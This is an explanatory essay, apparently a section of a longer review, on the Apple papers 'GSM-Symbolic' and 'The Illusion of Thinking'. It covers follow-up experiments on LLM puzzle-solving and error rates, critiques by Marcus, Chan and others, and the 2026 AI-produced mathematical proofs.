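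A constant error rate doesn't fit the Hanoi results well either. Near-perfect scores on five disks suggest an accuracy of about 99.9% per move, and at that rate the model would solve most eight-disk puzzles. A first error at around move 40 suggests about 97.5%, but at that rate the model would have failed more than half of the five-disk puzzles. Accuracy per move must have dropped as the puzzle grew.

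Appendix A.1 addresses the narrower argument that the mistakes come from randomness in how a model picks each token. The team re-ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so it always chose the most likely token, and the model collapsed on Hanoi at eight disks. With normal sampling, it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

Random sampling therefore doesn't seem to cause the Hanoi collapse, but errors could still accumulate without it, because the most likely token can be wrong. Temperature made a much bigger difference in Blocks World, where R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero and at 30 blocks with normal sampling. This contradicts the revised version's statement that the collapse came at roughly the same points across all puzzles.

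*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy changes over a long task that needs no planning. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words from the list and asked the models for a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Standard models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes, but the reasoning models in this experiment did not.

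The researchers also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models in Apple's study failed at execution, not reasoning, because they followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. This explanation fits Hanoi better than River Crossing, where Claude went wrong almost at once. The disagreement is also partly about what "reasoning" means, since Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps as part of it.

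### One move at a time

If models fail because they have to carry out a long solution in one go, splitting it up should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version of this with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

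Each call to the model gave it a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting positions. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model gets a move right with probability *p*, and its wrong answers all agree, the right answer wins the vote with probability

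1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)³)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The system then has a 99.9% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, compared with almost no chance without voting.

The error rate for a single move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. This counts against the view of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues that larger Hanoi positions are inherently harder, although in their tests Gemini had to continue from each position without being given a strategy. Ordinary software split up the work for GPT-4.1-mini, carried the positions forward and counted the votes, so the result doesn't show that a model could organize such a long solution itself.

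The method works less well for Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it with a strategy that, unlike Apple's algorithm, tells the model how to avoid dead ends. Both researchers have Apple affiliations, though neither worked on the 2025 paper. Their own method, LEAD, adds a step when the model's answers for a move disagree. The model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes a vote on those predictions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at its low reasoning setting, solved the whole puzzle.

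| Checkers of each color | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the success rate was 100% at 14 checkers, 0% at 15 and 96% at 16, so size alone can't explain the failures. Pushkin and Abbé found that the errors clustered on a few moves, which differed from model to model. When a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

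On the hardest moves the researchers examined, the models mostly lost count of identical checkers. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker to a long row of blue ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop a red one. Hanoi disks are easier to track because they are individually numbered. The researchers suggest numbering the checkers too, but have not tested this. Apple had asked only for a list of moves, but a model that tracks the board in its reasoning could lose count in the same way.

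## What links the two papers, and how were they read together?

Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar co-wrote both papers, each of which has six authors. Oncel Tuzel and Hooman Shahrokhi, an intern from Washington State University, worked only on "GSM-Symbolic". Parshin Shojaee, also an intern at the time, and Maxwell Horton joined for "The Illusion of Thinking", though Horton is also credited with feedback on the first paper.

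Some critics dismissed the second paper as an intern's work. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of neural networks, answered them in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025). He pointed out that Shojaee was a third-year PhD student with many conference papers, and that Mirzadeh, who has a PhD, shared lead authorship.

### A common design

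Both teams distrusted fixed benchmarks, and the second, Shojaee and colleagues, looked for direct evidence against them. They compared reasoning models with standard ones on competition math, letting both write the same total amount of text and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The standard models did about as well on MATH-500, an older problem set. They fell behind on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school contest, and further behind on the 2025 AIME.

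Reasoning may have helped more on the newer problems because they were harder, or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which suggests it was easier, yet the models scored lower. The team saw this as a possible sign of contamination, though the evidence is weak because different students take the contest each year. The scores fit both explanations, and the team turned to puzzles so it could control the difficulty.

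| | GSM-Symbolic (2024) | The Illusion of Thinking (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | School math questions generated from templates | Four puzzles with fixed rules |
| How difficulty rises | More clauses | More disks, checkers, pairs or blocks |
| Models | Mostly standard LLMs | Reasoning models, some paired with standard ones |
| What the team checked | Mainly final answers | Every move, including those in the working-out |
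| Help in the prompt | Solved versions of the same question | The solution algorithm |

Adding a clause to a GSM-Symbolic question can change the kind of calculation it requires, whereas adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi leaves the rules unchanged. The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking" are therefore a cleaner test of whether a model can apply known steps to larger inputs, an ability that "GSM-Symbolic" had already tied to reasoning.

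In the introduction to "GSM-Symbolic", Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that the chance of a right answer shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens that must be correct. They took this as a sign that LLMs are unreliable in complex reasoning. Critics of "The Illusion of Thinking" made much the same point to defend the models, and the Apple team then had to argue that random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse.

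Both teams also gave the models the method in the prompt, and most models still failed. That helps rule out ignorance of the method, but not other explanations. The kiwi question tests whether a model chooses the right operations, while eight-disk Hanoi mostly tests whether it can carry out 255 moves without an error. A model could have one weakness without the other, so the two failures need not share a cause.

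Both papers also invoke the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. The first paper uses it to separate comprehension from pattern matching, and the second uses it to explain why solving a puzzle with software wouldn't show understanding. The argument fits these experiments badly, because Searle's point is that the person's good answers don't prove understanding. If he is right, no puzzle score could prove it, with or without software.

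### From the first paper to the second

"The Illusion of Thinking" cites "GSM-Symbolic" three times. The first citation is in the introduction, where the team asks whether reasoning models can generalize or are using "different forms of pattern matching". The second is in the review of earlier work, where the team lists the 2024 paper among studies in which older LLMs reasoned poorly, then asks how far newer models have overcome those limitations. The third comes after the experiment with solution algorithms, where the team calls for research on how models manipulate symbols. There it cites its earlier paper alongside *The Algebraic Mind*, the 2001 book in which Marcus argued that AI needs machinery for working with variables, as in algebra. "GSM-Symbolic" cites the same book.

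To answer the new question, the team needed to check the models' reasoning move by move. OpenAI's o-series did not show its reasoning, so the team mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which did.

The wording of the conclusion also changed, becoming more cautious even though the title became bolder. In 2024, "GSM-Symbolic" hypothesized that LLMs "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". In 2025, "The Illusion of Thinking" found that reasoning models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", which leaves room for some reasoning below the threshold. Its conclusion doesn't mention pattern matching, and its limitations section describes the puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

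Other Apple research deals with the same weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite *When Can Transformers Reason With Abstract Symbols?* (2024), which Bengio co-wrote, when they concede that models seem to understand symbols and can work with them "to some limited degree". Another project, AbstRaL, aims to correct the weakness through training. That approach is more hopeful than the view of Mirzadeh and colleagues, who doubted that fine-tuning could easily fix the problem.

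### Marcus's argument

Marcus had connected the two kinds of failure before "The Illusion of Thinking" appeared. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* (2024), he called "GSM-Symbolic" superb and its result on irrelevant clauses particularly damning. He discussed it alongside the failures of LLMs at multiplying long numbers and a test by Subbarao Kambhampati's team at Arizona State University, in which o1 did acceptably on small problems and much worse on larger ones. When the Apple team reported a similar decline on puzzles, he called the new paper "a powerful followup to one from many of the same authors last year" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025).

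Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training examples and tend to break down outside it. He sees both papers as evidence of this, since GSM-Symbolic alters math questions and "The Illusion of Thinking" adds disks to the Tower of Hanoi. If he is right, success on an easy problem is poor evidence that a model can solve a harder one, and a model that solves Hanoi with four disks may "seduce" its user into believing it has a general solution. Ordinary programs don't have this problem, and Marcus notes that Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. He concludes that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms. He also thinks they have only a remote chance of becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his view should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers.

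He extends this to safety. He sees little hope for alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) without reliability, and he wouldn't entrust global infrastructure or the future of humanity to a system that can't do arithmetic. These inferences are his own. Neither "GSM-Symbolic" nor "The Illusion of Thinking" makes an argument about existential risk.

The starting point is the hardest part to support with the Apple results. Neither team inspected the models' training data, so neither could show that a failed question lay outside it. The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward example because, as Marcus points out, the web is full of programs that solve it. Long written-out solutions may still be rare. But without a way to check, any question a model gets wrong could be labelled "outside the training distribution".

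The conclusion about AGI depends on whether the LLM is judged alone or together with its tools. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argued in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that an LLM with a code interpreter can solve these puzzles easily, and asked why anyone should judge the LLM alone. Marcus accepts that models can sometimes solve the puzzles with code. He calls this a huge win for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as programs and logic. Chan and Marcus largely agree about what the combined system can do, but disagree about whether its success counts in favor of LLMs.

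### People also fail at long puzzles

Many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which Marcus presents as the weakness in the paper's argument. He credits the objection to an anonymous account on X and answers that people invented computers and calculators to avoid exactly such errors. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, and that LLMs, with gigabytes of it, shouldn't have the same excuse.

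This defends a high standard for AGI, but it doesn't show that the models can't reason, since many people would fall short of the same standard. Mirzadeh gave a different reply in a message that Marcus published, writing that the team was not claiming that models have limits and humans don't. Mirzadeh said the team's evidence was the models' written reasoning and their failure to improve when given the algorithm, which showed that "their process is not logical and intelligent."

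Mirzadeh is right that the process matters more than the score. But the argument needs a comparison with how people work through the same puzzles, and the team did not test any people. Someone who knows the rule for Hanoi could still lose their place while writing out 255 moves, and few would conclude that they can't think logically. The message is also stronger than the paper, where the wording is "raising questions" about the models' reasoning.

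Farajtabar's public summary of the first paper similarly went beyond its text. In a thread on X that Marcus quotes, he wrote that pattern matching better explains the models' behavior, and that it is "so fragile, in fact, that changing names can alter results by ~10%". "GSM-Symbolic" says that reasoning in LLMs "may be" closer to pattern matching, and reports that the models are somewhat robust to new names. A ten-point gap between a model's best and worst test sets is compatible with that robustness, but a reader of the thread could easily mistake the gap for a ten-point drop.

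Chan applies the human comparison to himself, saying he almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error and would write a program instead. By the paper's logic, he would lack generalizable reasoning. Much of his thinking also feels to him like pattern matching at ever higher levels. He suggests that a learner may start by memorizing examples, then learn shallow rules of thumb, and eventually learn deeper ones that work on new problems.

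Chan was writing about "The Illusion of Thinking", but the point is a more serious challenge to "GSM-Symbolic", which defines reasoning by contrast with memorization and imitation. If reasoning differs from these only in degree, a fall in accuracy shows how far a model's rules of thumb extend, but it can't show that the model has nothing else.

### Joint criticism and parallel criticism

Few critics address both papers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* deals with the first, and its authors describe their main message as methodological, namely that claims that LLMs can or can't reason require statistical rigor. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues re-tested only the second. Sean Goedecke, in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), objects to the second paper though he does not believe language models are on the path to superintelligence.

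Critics raised similar objections to both papers. In each case they offered an ordinary explanation for the models' errors that the Apple team had not ruled out, pointing to ambiguous clauses in "GSM-Symbolic" and impossible puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking."

Chan is an exception, because he discusses both papers and prefers the first. He calls the second generally sloppy, though no worse than the average submission to a machine-learning conference. When he reran the Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, described the correct algorithm and then gave a wrong list of moves without working through it. Chan therefore thought the drop in thinking tokens looked like good judgment. His explanation doesn't cover the failures at eight disks, where the collapse Apple reported had already begun.

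His list of better criticisms includes LLMs' sensitivity to prompt wording. His example is GSM-NoOp, "from the Illusion of Thinking authors". He adds that models seem to be getting harder to trick and that framing influences people too.

In a footnote, Chan gives what he considers the best argument for "The Illusion of Thinking", and it resembles the name changes in "GSM-Symbolic". Models seemed to do much better on River Crossing with three pairs when he used one of the puzzle's common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of Apple's actors and agents. Sometimes a model gave the right final answer even though its reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that the model remembered a solution.

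This evidence is informal and includes no counts. If it holds up, it supports the Apple team's suspicion about memorization but not their idea that such puzzles are scarce on the web, since Chan easily found solutions for three pairs, including on Wikipedia. Unfamiliar characters may have kept the models from recalling those solutions. Chan also concludes, in the models' favor, that a model that fails under the unfamiliar names is apparently trying to solve the puzzle rather than reciting an answer.

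Simon Willison (2025), a blogger who writes about using LLMs, commented on Marcus's *Seven replies* that the second paper seemed to him a more thorough example of the many trick questions that expose failings in LLMs. He had only skimmed the paper and thought it got far more attention than it deserved. "Trick question" describes GSM-NoOp better, since its questions contain something misleading, while Hanoi has nothing misleading in it and is difficult because of its length. Willison disagreed with Marcus mainly about whether it matters if LLMs lead to AGI. He cares only whether they are useful once people understand their limits. Marcus replied that their usefulness doesn't stop him from disputing claims that AGI is imminent.

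Popular accounts applied the first paper's explanation to the second paper's results. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes Ruben Hassid, who runs an AI writing tool company, as saying that reasoning models "just memorize patterns really well". The second paper had raised that possibility as a question. Coverage of the first paper had also drawn conclusions about AGI. In IBM's *AI's mathematical mirage*, Minhas, an outside expert, takes "GSM-Symbolic" as a sign that AGI has not arrived and predicts that all models would "perform terribly" on more complex reasoning problems.

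A reader commenting under *Seven replies* repeats a theory about Apple's motives, that the company was behind in AI and published the paper to reduce the hype. The reader offers no evidence and calls the idea almost a conspiracy theory.

### The proofs of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is extremely hard to compute. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. That proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

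Aaronson titled his post on it *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He uses "stochastic parrots" ironically; the term dates from 2021 and expresses the idea that LLMs string words together without regard to meaning. He doesn't mention either Apple paper, but the proofs directly test their shared thesis. Proving an open conjecture meets the first paper's requirement of a novel goal much better than answering a school math question with new numbers, because the models had no existing solution to copy.

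An AI's proof can also use a new method. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and uses a strange recursive construction. This could still be called pattern matching, but pattern matching that produces such proofs is no longer the kind of limitation that GSM-Symbolic described.

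The proofs count against extending the conclusion to LLMs in general, and against Farajtabar's expectation that larger models would be better pattern matchers but not necessarily better reasoners. The proofs don't invalidate the scores in either paper, which came from much older models.

They are weaker evidence about long, error-free execution. Lean rejects a proof that contains an invalid step, just as an illegal move made a puzzle solution wrong in Apple's tests. But a model working with Lean can receive the error message and try again, while the models Apple tested got no such feedback. Marcus could also count such a system as neurosymbolic, since Lean is a symbolic tool. That reply may not cover every result, because only some of OpenAI's 372 came with a Lean proof.

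The proofs also don't show that models are reliable on easy or altered tasks. A mathematician needs only one valid proof, however many attempts fail, but someone who asks about kiwis needs the right answer every time. A list of 372 successes doesn't include a failure rate. In Akimitsu's economics test from the same year, irrelevant passages still misled nearly every model. Even in the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, Moshkovitz found many of the citations irrelevant and confusing, and had to ask an AI model to piece together one part of the argument from claims scattered across the text.
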